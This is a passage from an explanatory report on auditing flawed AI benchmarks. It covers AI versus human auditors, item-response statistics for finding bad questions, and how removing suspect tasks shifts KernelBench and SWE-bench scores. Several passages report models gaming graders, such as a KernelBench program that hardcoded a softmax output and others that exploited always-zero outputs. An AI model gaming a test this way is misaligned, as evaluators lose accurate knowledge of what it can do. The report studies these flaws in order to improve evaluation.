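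Researchers have nevertheless re-checked some well-known benchmarks. Tu and colleagues cite MMLU-Redux, which re-annotates MMLU; a manual revision of the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH; and HLE-Verified, which revises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), HLE-Verified separates verified, revised and uncertain questions. The uncertain group is useful for questions this hard, because even a specialist may be unable to confirm an answer. Reviewers of software tasks could use a similar label for tasks they still disagree on.

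### AI auditors compared with experts

AI auditors make it affordable to check a whole suite. Tu and colleagues used five models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. By comparison, Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking AI flags on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task.

The savings are worth little if the auditor is often wrong and nobody checks its results. Lange and colleagues used a language model to identify inefficient KernelBench baselines, and Wiedemann and colleagues found that the model was sometimes wrong. They do not say how often, so it is unclear how many of the 62 tasks dropped solely because the model flagged them should have been removed.

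Several studies from 2026 measure how often AI auditors are right. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable correct solution would pass a task's tests. They gave the models only the prompt and the tests, and flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable correct solution would fail.

To measure accuracy, the researchers needed tasks whose status was already known:

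- **Overly strict:** They used 112 tasks for which all three of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had said the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired for the same fault.
- **Sound:** They used 157 Verified tasks that all three reviewers had cleared and that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved, with solutions that differed from one another.

They developed the prompt on 40% of these tasks and then tested it once on the rest:

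| Judge | Overly strict tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 89% | 4% |
| Claude alone | 89% | 4% |
| GPT alone | 94% | 18% |

Requiring agreement removed most of GPT's false alarms, but the pair did no better than Claude alone.

These results are for clear cases, and accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower. One sign of this is that agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.82 on the test tasks but only 0.61 on the whole of SWE-bench Verified. The pair also caught fewer of the overly strict tasks from SWE-bench Pro (78%) than from the original SWE-bench (97%). The researchers had no known-sound tasks from Pro, so the false-alarm rate on that benchmark, where they flagged 258 tasks, is unknown.

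Tu and colleagues set a harder test, in which the auditor had to identify the specific fault. Experts had revised 17 of the 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate problems. The number that the AI auditors found depends on how many of the five models had to agree:

| A problem counts as found if | Problems found (of 24) |
|---|---|
| the best single model identifies it | 13 |
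| at least one of five models identifies it | 20 |
| at least two identify it | 15 |
| at least three identify it | 11 |

The five models reported 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Most of these were vague complaints, disputes about defensible scientific choices or minor requests for clarification. Only 24 described a clear contradiction, and they covered five distinct problems. All five models reported one of these problems, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, but the experts had not mentioned it in their revisions.

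Accepting every model's findings makes sense as a first pass if people will review the results. A rule that removes tasks automatically should require the models to agree, even though it will miss more faults.

An auditor can also flag a defective task for the wrong reason, which doesn't help whoever has to repair it. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, tested auditors on defects that benchmark developers had already acknowledged. Counting any flag on a defective task as a success overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. An auditor based on GPT-5.4 identified the true cause of 35–60% of the defects, though newer models may do better.

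AI auditors may also judge prompts more reliably than tests. Aggarwal and Hu describe an earlier tool, SPICE, that tried to reproduce the majority ratings of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers on 110 tasks. It matched them 87.3% of the time on the clarity of the issue but only 68.5% on the tests.

AI auditors raise enough false alarms that people should check their flags before acting on them. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected the AI's flags on 45 of 200 tasks. Many of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution, but such instructions are hard to distinguish from ones that are merely detailed. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, AI agents collected evidence and proposed repairs, and the maintainers decided which repairs to accept and released them as version 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

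### Confirming a fault by running code

Some faults become visible only when someone tries to solve the task. Dan and colleagues used two AI audits. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. The second examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and scaffold to check whether the rejected solutions fit a reasonable reading of the instructions. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed.

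In one of these tasks, the model had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions told it to use the folder name when an application's own name was unreadable. Two of the four combinations did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

*Veritas* (2026) counts an AI auditor's finding only if running the grader confirms it. One agent reads the grader's code and writes submissions it expects the grader to misjudge, and a second agent tries to refute each finding. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the graders of 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong submission or rejected a correct one. Across the study's six benchmarks, overly lenient graders were more common than overly strict ones. Audits that start from failed attempts are likely to miss overly lenient graders.

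The same study also ran checks that don't depend on how the prompt is interpreted. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers removed one block of changes from each reference solution and reran the tests. The incomplete solution still received full marks in 36 of 106 tasks, although some of the removed blocks may not have been essential. In MCP-Atlas, where a language model does the grading, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when the model graded the same input again.

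It is harder to confirm that a test is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, changing only requirements that the prompt did not specify. A loosened test counted as valid only if the unrepaired code still failed it, the reference solution passed it, and other solutions that had passed before still did. Of 2,186 solutions that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones.

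Loosening a sound test also lets more solutions pass, so the researchers ran a comparison on tasks that neither judge had flagged. When they forced the model to loosen one requirement in these tasks, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them. Some of the 61% may be wrong in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so its edits are not an independent check on its own flags.

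Dan and colleagues used people to check their repairs. After an engineer had edited a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. The team released the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the instructions were sufficient for one competent reader, but another reader might make a reasonable choice that the tests reject.

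## Evidence from patterns of success across many models

Expert review can take hours per task, so reviewers of a large suite need a quick way to decide which tasks to check first. Exam designers face the same problem and use item analysis to find questions whose results do not fit the rest of the exam. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) point out in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that designers of high-stakes exams usually try out their questions and drop the bad ones before the exam counts, while AI benchmarks may contain thousands of questions with little such vetting. Item analysis requires only a record of which models passed which tasks, so anyone can apply it to published results.

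### How item analysis works

The first step is to arrange the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. In this made-up example, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
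| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of models passing | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 33% | |
| Correlation with score on the other tasks | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.87 | |

The share of models that pass a task measures its difficulty. The correlation measures whether the models that pass the task also do well on the other four. The total excludes the task's own results because including them would raise the correlation. With task 5 included, its correlation would be −0.75 instead of −0.87.

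Tasks 4 and 5 are equally difficult, but the two strongest models pass task 4 and the two weakest pass task 5. A wrong answer key for task 5 would explain this, because models that work out the right answer would fail, and a weaker model would pass when its mistake happened to match the key. If models A to D all gave the right answer to task 5, correcting the key would break the tie between D and E, raising D's total from 2 to 3 and lowering E's from 2 to 1.

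Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. If two of the six passed a task purely by luck, they would be the two weakest 1 time in 15, so this would happen often in a suite with hundreds of tasks.

### The Fantastic Bugs study

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tested three statistics of this kind:

| Statistic | What it measures | A known weakness |
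|---|---|---|
| Item-total correlation | how closely passing the task tracks the total score | it cannot get very high when nearly all models pass or nearly all fail |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | how closely the task tracks each other task, treating a pass as a score above a cutoff on a bell-shaped scale | it is unstable when some combination of passes and failures never occurs |
| Item scalability | how far the task's links to other tasks exceed what chance would produce | the threshold for a bad task is arbitrary |

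Their argument starts from the common practice of reporting an average score. If the average captures everything that the results reveal about a model's ability, then the models differ along a single scale of ability. The chance that a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty z then follows a formula called the Rasch model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Under this formula, stronger models are more likely to pass each task, so no task should correlate negatively with another task or with the total score. This conclusion also requires that, among models of equal ability, passing one task does not make passing another more likely.

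The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The proof about correlations requires only that the chance of passing rises with ability. A negative correlation is therefore a warning sign even when the average is a crude summary, as long as a single ability accounts for most of the results.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks: grade-school math (GSM8K), AI safety (AIR-Bench), Thai exams (ThaiExam), medical board exams (MedQA), common-sense science (OpenbookQA) and four selections from MMLU. The benchmarks have 252 to 5,693 questions each, with results from 40 to 91 models. The team used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Reviewers with relevant knowledge, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, checked most of these questions.

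Across the nine benchmarks, the highest share of flagged questions with real flaws was 84% (42 of 50). Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a university news article, presents 84% as the result for all nine benchmarks combined. It also says that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but the paper's 5% is a share of GSM8K's questions.

Some of the flaws explain why weaker models did better. One AIR-Bench prompt asks for a story about a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. The benchmark tests whether models avoid negative stereotypes, so models that misread the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

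A high share of real flaws is less impressive when flaws are common. A manual check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30 invalid, so 50 questions picked at random would have included about 15 invalid ones. About 28 of the 30 had grading faults, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". The statistics still led the reviewer to 16 invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier expert re-annotation had missed, but no single statistic found every question known to be invalid.

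To save reviewers' time, the team also tried OpenAI's model o1 as a first reviewer of the same 100 questions. Given each question, its answer key and several models' responses, o1 labelled the question valid or invalid, named the type of fault if there was one, and gave a short reason for a person to check. Truong and colleagues report 98% precision, which would mean that 98% of the questions o1 flagged were invalid. But with about 30 invalid questions, a single false alarm would lower precision to about 97%, so the figure may instead mean that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right.

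### DeepSeek-R1's change of rank

Flawed questions can greatly change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterward. They give this example when discussing the earlier re-annotation, so it is evidence of the harm bad questions do, but little evidence of how well their own statistics work.

Such a jump does not require a large change in score. On an easy benchmark, many models have nearly the same score, so a few points can move a model dozens of places. The re-annotation marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid. A model that failed only those 88 would score 91%, and dropping them would raise its score to 100%.

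### Fitting a curve to each question

Item response theory replaces the single correlation with a curve that gives the chance of passing at each level of ability. The Rasch model is its simplest form. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four numbers per question:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model passes, for instance by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes.

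The ceiling should be close to 1 if the answer key is correct, but strong models should almost never pass if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. They used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks: three ordinary multiple-choice tests and four preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of several responses.

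The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions that had fitted curves. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. These figures imply that the method missed roughly four in ten of the bad questions. One flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150, and 240 isn't among the options. The error was copied from GSM8K.

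GPT-5.4 produced most of the verdicts behind these percentages and was given other models' arguments for and against each label. Its verdicts are not a fully independent check on the method, because the method looks for questions where strong models disagree with the key. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes rated a label correct when both answers were acceptable.

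Their most useful result for other teams may be how accuracy depends on the number of models. The table gives the share of the 100 most suspicious questions that had a wrong label, leaving out matters of taste. The last column is for a simpler method, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key:

| Models | Curve fitting | Disagreement of the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
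| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Curve fitting is clearly better with about 30 or more models, but has no advantage with 15 or fewer. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Variety matters because models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so 80 models provide less information than 80 unrelated students would.

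Simple statistics also hold up well in Hardy and colleagues' comparison. Their new statistic measures how well a rising curve predicts results on one question from results on another, and then averages over many pairs. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random bad question as more suspicious than a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than luck:

| Method | High school math | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
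|---|---|---|---|
| New statistic | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with the rest of the score | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difficulty alone | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The new statistic helps identify flawed questions on one benchmark and makes almost no difference on the other two. Difficulty alone is the worst way to identify them, since many hard questions are sound.

### Sound tasks that look bad

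A task can correlate weakly with the total score because it tests a different skill from the rest of the suite. Suppose a suite has 95 math problems and 5 questions on Thai grammar. If skill at Thai is unrelated to skill at math among the models tested, the grammar questions will correlate only weakly with the total. If the models that are best at Thai happen to be weak at math, the correlation will be negative. Deleting the five questions would make the suite more consistent but would also stop it from testing Thai grammar. Hardy and colleagues recommend running the analysis separately for each topic when a test covers several skills.

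A sound question with a tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern of model answers as a question with a wrong key. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions whose writers designed the wrong options to fool people outside the field. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of 165 questions in its Diamond subset, where two other experts had to answer each question correctly. On these six, weak models guessed almost at random while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed that the experts' answers were right, so a few of the six could have wrong keys.

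How many tasks look bad also depends on which models take the test. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall results on a benchmark, ran each one 20 times on every question, and flagged questions where weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with three sets of models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
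|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The share of GSM8K questions flagged ranges from 4% to 28%, depending on which models are used. Models in one family differ mainly in size, so the larger ones tend to be better at everything. Models from different families have different strengths, which creates reversals even on sound questions. Using a variety of models helps to expose bad questions, but it can therefore also flag sound ones, especially with only six models. It is also hard to believe that half of GPQA is flawed.

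For these reasons, the statistics justify reviewing a flagged question but not deleting it. Land and Bikel call their output a review queue and warn that reviewers cannot distinguish a wrong label from a tempting wrong answer from results alone. Deleting all 874 flagged questions would have removed about 166 that GPT-5.4 did not judge to be flawed.

### Bad tasks that look sound

Item analysis also misses faults that affect all models alike. If a grader rejects every answer or accepts every answer, the results do not vary, and the correlation has no value at all. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer. (The other six of their 114 models were reward models, which score responses instead of writing them.)

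Some flaws make a task look better in item analysis than a sound one. In KernelBench, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, found the shortcut in the three tasks whose output is always zero. If only strong models notice such a shortcut, success on the task will correlate well with the total score, and the task will pass item analysis. Checking the outputs directly or running a trivial solver is a better way to find this kind of fault.

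Training leakage can also hide a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel tested for this by measuring how often reward models agreed with labels that their method had flagged as wrong in preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the results don't show which.

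### Tasks that no model solves

When every model fails a task, the task may be broken or just hard. The chance of passing by luck can help tell which. The questions that Land and Bikel set aside included 27 that all the generative models had failed. Nearly all of them offered only two options, so random guessing would have produced about 50 passes per question. Something must have steered the models away from the listed answer. Land and Bikel inspected all 27 and concluded that 22 had the wrong label and the other 5 were matters of taste.

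The same reasoning does not apply when models have almost no chance of guessing correctly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models tested solved none. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17, according to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, 2026). Deleting every task that all five models failed would therefore have removed at least 15 tasks that turned out to be solvable within about two months.

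It is reasonable to keep these tasks because a model can disprove a false conjecture, although a conjecture could in principle be impossible to prove or disprove. In other benchmarks of open problems, a model must produce an object, such as a graph with certain properties, and a task is unsolvable if no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom cite one whose developers estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. When every model fails a task in that benchmark, it is much harder to tell whether the task is unsolvable or just too difficult for them.

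### Tasks that every model solves

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and every model on a leaderboard passes the same 60. Two of the models score 90% and 80%. Without those 60 tasks, the first passes 30 of 40 and the second 20 of 40, so their scores become 75% and 50%. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 25.

The gap can grow further if the rule for dropping tasks considers only these two models. Suppose that they both pass 15 of the remaining 40 tasks, that the first alone passes 15, that the second alone passes 5, and that both fail 5:

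| Tasks kept | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| The 40 that at least one model on the leaderboard fails | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| The 25 that at least one of these two models fails | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The evidence that the first model is better is equally strong in all three rows, because it comes only from the 20 tasks that exactly one of the two models passes. The first model passes 15 of these and the second passes 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

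Dropping easy tasks saves money and makes differences between models easier to see. However, the resulting 75% describes performance only on tasks that are still difficult for current models, and adding one weaker model to the leaderboard could change which tasks are kept.

### Choosing tasks that separate models

Several recent studies go further and select the most informative tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, defines signal as a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise as the random variation in a model's score from one training step to the next. Across 30 benchmarks and 375 models, decisions based on small experiments were more reliable when the benchmark had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Dropping noisy groups of tasks also made combined scores more reliable. This helps developers compare two ways of training a model,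 but a noisy group of tasks can still test something important.

Item response theory can make a test much shorter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, at 97–99% lower cost. However, different models may answer different questions, and ten questions reveal little about rare failures.

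The choice of questions can depend heavily on the models used to make it. Hu and colleagues picked 100 questions from each benchmark, favoring those where performance rises sharply from weaker to stronger models. On GPQA, the gaps between the Qwen3 models were 2.9 times as large as on the full benchmark when they chose the questions using those same models, but only 1.5 times as large when they used models from several families.

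On MATH, the models used to choose questions also affected the ranking. Questions chosen with the Qwen3 models ranked those models in the same order as the full benchmark. Questions chosen with models from several families gave an average rank agreement of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This means about two of the 15 pairs among the six models were in a different order than on the full benchmark.

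Choosing tasks this way does not repair them either. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats choosing questions and averaging results as one problem, which it calls benchmark refinement, and notes that many studies take the score on each question as given. If the grader makes errors, choosing questions better may avoid some of them, but it can also favor a flawed task that happens to separate the models well.

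## Evidence from recomputing scores without the suspect tasks

Each of the methods described so far produces a list of suspect tasks. Recomputing the score without those tasks shows how much they matter. Suppose a model passes P of a suite's N tasks, and the list contains R tasks, of which the model passed q. Its score on the filtered set is

(P − q) / (N − R)

Removing suspect tasks raises a model's score only if the model did worse on those tasks than on the whole suite. A score can stay the same after many tasks are removed, and removing just a few can change which model leads, so anyone recomputing a score needs the result for every task. Ouyang and colleagues have released these results for 19 systems on the original 250 KernelBench tasks. They cover only correctness, so they can be used to recompute a pass rate but not a speedup.

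### From 3.13x to 1.49x

Lange and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.13x for their own system on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. When they dropped the tasks their rules flagged, the average fell to 1.49x.

Both figures are probably arithmetic means, since Wiedemann and colleagues list the 1.49x among arithmetic means in their own results. If so, the speedups add up to 626 on the full set and to about 167 on the 112 tasks that remain, which means the 88 dropped tasks averaged about 5.2x. Two programs contribute a large part of that. The one that hardcoded a softmax output of 1 ran 124 times as fast as the baseline, and the one for the diagonal matrix task ran 51 times as fast. The two middle rows of this table are estimates based on those figures:

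| Tasks dropped | Tasks left | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3.13x |
| The softmax task | 199 | 2.52x |
| The softmax and diagonal matrix tasks | 198 | 2.28x |
| All 88 flagged tasks | 112 | 1.49x |

Two of the 200 tasks therefore account for about half of the fall. A geometric mean would have been much less sensitive to these two tasks, because they raise it by only about 4%.

The other 86 flagged tasks averaged about 3.3x. Of these, 61 were flagged only for inefficient baselines, and some of those, such as the GELU task, are fair tests of GPU programming. The average therefore fell from 3.13x to 1.49x not only because cheating was removed, but also because the remaining tasks leave less room for honest improvement. So although 3.13x overstates the system's skill, 1.49x may understate it.

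The choice of average still matters after filtering. Wiedemann and colleagues ran their system on Lange and colleagues' filtered set and got an arithmetic mean speedup of 2.32x but a geometric mean of only 1.38x, so some very large speedups must remain. They show their 2.32x beside the earlier 1.49x. The tasks are the same, but the baselines differ because Wiedemann and colleagues used an Intel GPU and Lange and colleagues used an Nvidia H100.

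### How many tasks each group removed

Researchers have removed anywhere from 1% to 44% of the KernelBench tasks they considered:

| Group | Version | Tasks removed | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | original | 45 of 250 (18%) | outputs too small, too constant or too uniform |
| Lange and colleagues | original | 88 of 200 (44%) | similar output rules, plus inefficient baselines |
| Lange and colleagues, output rules only | original | 26 of 200 (13%) | similar output rules |
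| Wiedemann and colleagues, rules they did not dispute | probably original | 27 of 250 (11%) | output rules except axis uniformity |
| Zhang and colleagues | probably v0.1 | 3 of 250 (1%) | output provably always zero |

METR reports removing 45 tasks, and this figure is the most reliable because METR did the filtering. Scaling Intelligence Lab writes that METR removed 43, and Lange and colleagues put the number of problematic tasks at about 40. METR also added 14 new tasks, so its final suite had 219.

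Lange and colleagues' tables list 19 tasks in level 1 and 69 in level 2, for a total of 88. Wiedemann and colleagues say they used the same filtered set, but they count 111 remaining tasks, which implies 89 removals, with the extra one in level 1. One task makes little difference to the average, but the discrepancy shows why a list of task numbers is more useful than a count.

Wiedemann and colleagues considered a rule that flags 27 tasks but did not use it in their experiments. According to Lange and colleagues' tables, the same three output rules flag 22 tasks in levels 1 and 2, so about 5 of the 27 should be in level 3. METR's filters resemble the output rules but removed 45 tasks. If METR had used the same thresholds, about 19 of those 45 would have to be in level 3, which seems too many, so it probably used stricter thresholds.

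Zhang and colleagues' count is not directly comparable with the others. They may have used v0.1, in which Scaling Intelligence Lab had already repaired or replaced many of the worst tasks. Zhang and colleagues' rule is also much narrower, because it requires a proof that the output is constant.

### When an audit follows one model's failures

A one-sided audit can change a comparison between two models even when every task it removes is broken. Suppose models A and B each pass 70 of 100 tasks. Twenty tasks are broken because their graders require a detail that the prompt omits, and each model happens to guess some of those details:

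| Tasks | Number | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Broken, all failed by A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Broken, all failed by B | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The models are equally good on the sound tasks. The result depends on which broken tasks a team removes:

| Tasks removed | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| The ten in the first broken group | 77.8% | 71.1% |
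| All 14 broken tasks that A failed | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| All 20 broken tasks | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A thorough audit of A's failures would produce the third row, since A also failed four tasks in the second group. Finding more broken tasks this way does not reduce the bias, because removing only tasks that A failed never removes any of A's passes but can remove several of B's. The audit therefore always helps A at least as much as it helps B.

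Counting the removed tasks that only A passed and those that only B passed can reveal this problem. In this example the split is 0 to 6. If each such task were equally likely to favor either model, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified by looking at where its own model o3 failed. Dropping the 82 flawed ones would therefore tend to favor o3 and any models that fail the same tasks. Auditing every task that at least one of the compared models failed would be fairer, but it would still miss tasks that every model passed only because the grader was too lenient.

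A random sample avoids both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The audit most often found that the tests were too lenient. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The post quotes Claude's analysis of this task, so at least some of its findings come from an AI auditor.

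In OpenAI's July audit, by contrast, low-coverage tests were the engineers' main complaint in only about 69 of 249 broken tasks. The random audit may have found more lenient tests because it did not use an automated filter to choose tasks. But its sample of 100 tasks is too small to give precise filtered scores. If 70 of the tasks were sound and a model passed 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 points.

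### Score ceilings on SWE-bench

A common shortcut is to estimate the highest possible score by subtracting the share of flawed tasks from 100%. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which would put the maximum at 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would seem to leave almost no room for improvement.

This is misleading because a flawed task is not always impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 404 of the 500 tasks, and its score on the other 418 depends on how many of the 82 it passed:

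| Flawed tasks passed | Score on the remaining 418 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 31 | 89% |
| 82 | 77% |

Some of the 362 tasks outside that audit may also be flawed. Their graders must accept at least some solutions, because o3 solved these tasks consistently. So any remaining flaws are more likely to be lenient tests, which inflate scores, than tests that no reasonable solution can pass.

On SWE-bench Pro, the leading model's 80.3% (587 tasks) is already above the ceiling implied by each of OpenAI's two reviews:

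| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Supposed ceiling | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes that low-coverage tests cannot explain | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The minimums of 56 and 105 assume that the model passed every other task. If it passed 95% of them, it must have passed about 83 or 129 of the broken ones.

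If the reviewers' main labels are right, lenient tests cannot explain all of these passes, and the rest must come from inference, luck or training leakage. But the reviewers often gave a task several labels, so some tasks whose main fault was something else may also have had lenient tests.

Without the 200 tasks, the model's score could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and without the 249 it could be from 70% to 100%, so 80.3% could be too high or too low. OpenAI responded by withdrawing its recommendation to use the benchmark.

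If the engineers' count of broken tasks is roughly right, flawed tasks can explain only part of the progress on the benchmark. Over eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, a gain of 417 tasks. Even if all 249 tasks the engineers judged broken had gone from fail to pass, at least 168 of the gains would have come from the other 482 tasks. The pass rate on those tasks must therefore have risen by at least 35 points. Flawed tasks could still account for up to 60% of the gain, and they make the exact score unreliable.

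Even small exclusions can matter when leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that passes 400 of them scores 82.6%. On all 500 tasks, the same model could score from 80.0% to 83.2%, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it passed.

### Exclusions that depend on the model

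Some scoring rules remove different tasks for different models. Zhang and colleagues average speedups only over the tasks that a model solved, so failing a task can raise the model's average.

Suppose a thorough model solves ten tasks, five at 2x and five at 0.5x. A selective model does equally well on the first five and fails the rest:

| Summary | Thorough model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
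| Geometric mean over solved tasks | 1.00x | 2.00x |
| Geometric mean, minimum 1x per task | 1.41x | 1.41x |
| Arithmetic mean, failures count as 0x | 1.25x | 1.00x |
| fast_1 | 50% | 50% |

The selective model did nothing better than the thorough one, yet its average over solved tasks is twice as high.

METR's minimum of 1x avoids this because every task counts for every model. It suits someone who would keep the reference program whenever the model's program is wrong or slower. But it gives a correct but slower program the same score as a failure, and the average can never fall below 1x. METR's 1.81x for OpenAI's o3-mini therefore cannot be compared directly with the 0.88x that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-5.5. With METR's minimum, GPT-5.5 would also average more than 1x, since it beats the baseline on 53% of tasks.

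Zhang and colleagues' overall results show how much the choice of denominator can matter. The last column here divides the number of tasks on which a model beat the baseline by the number it solved:

| Model | Solved | Speedup on solved tasks | Beats baseline, share of all 247 tasks | Beats baseline, share of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88x | 53.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80x | 51.4% | 56.7% |
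| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48x | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60x | 42.1% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47x | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57x | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61x | 39.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads when all tasks count, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads when only solved tasks count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is last by share of all tasks won but third by average speedup. This larger change comes from both the tasks counted and the metric, since average speedup depends on how slow the losing programs are and the share of wins does not.

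At level 1, Claude Opus 4.8 may score higher than Opus 4.7 only because it solved fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.53x over the 75 tasks it solved, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.46x over 95. If Opus 4.7 solved the same 75 tasks equally fast, then 20 more solutions running at about 0.27x would lower its average from 0.53x to 0.46x. The two models beat the baseline on nearly the same number of tasks, 34 and 35.

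Excluding individual programs can have a similar effect. METR discarded 17 model-written programs that used CUDA streams, a way of running several GPU operations at once, because it could not time them reliably. The exclusion was reasonable, but it affected only models that used this technique. METR ran many attempts per task, which limits this effect because another attempt can replace a discarded program.

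### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the rule

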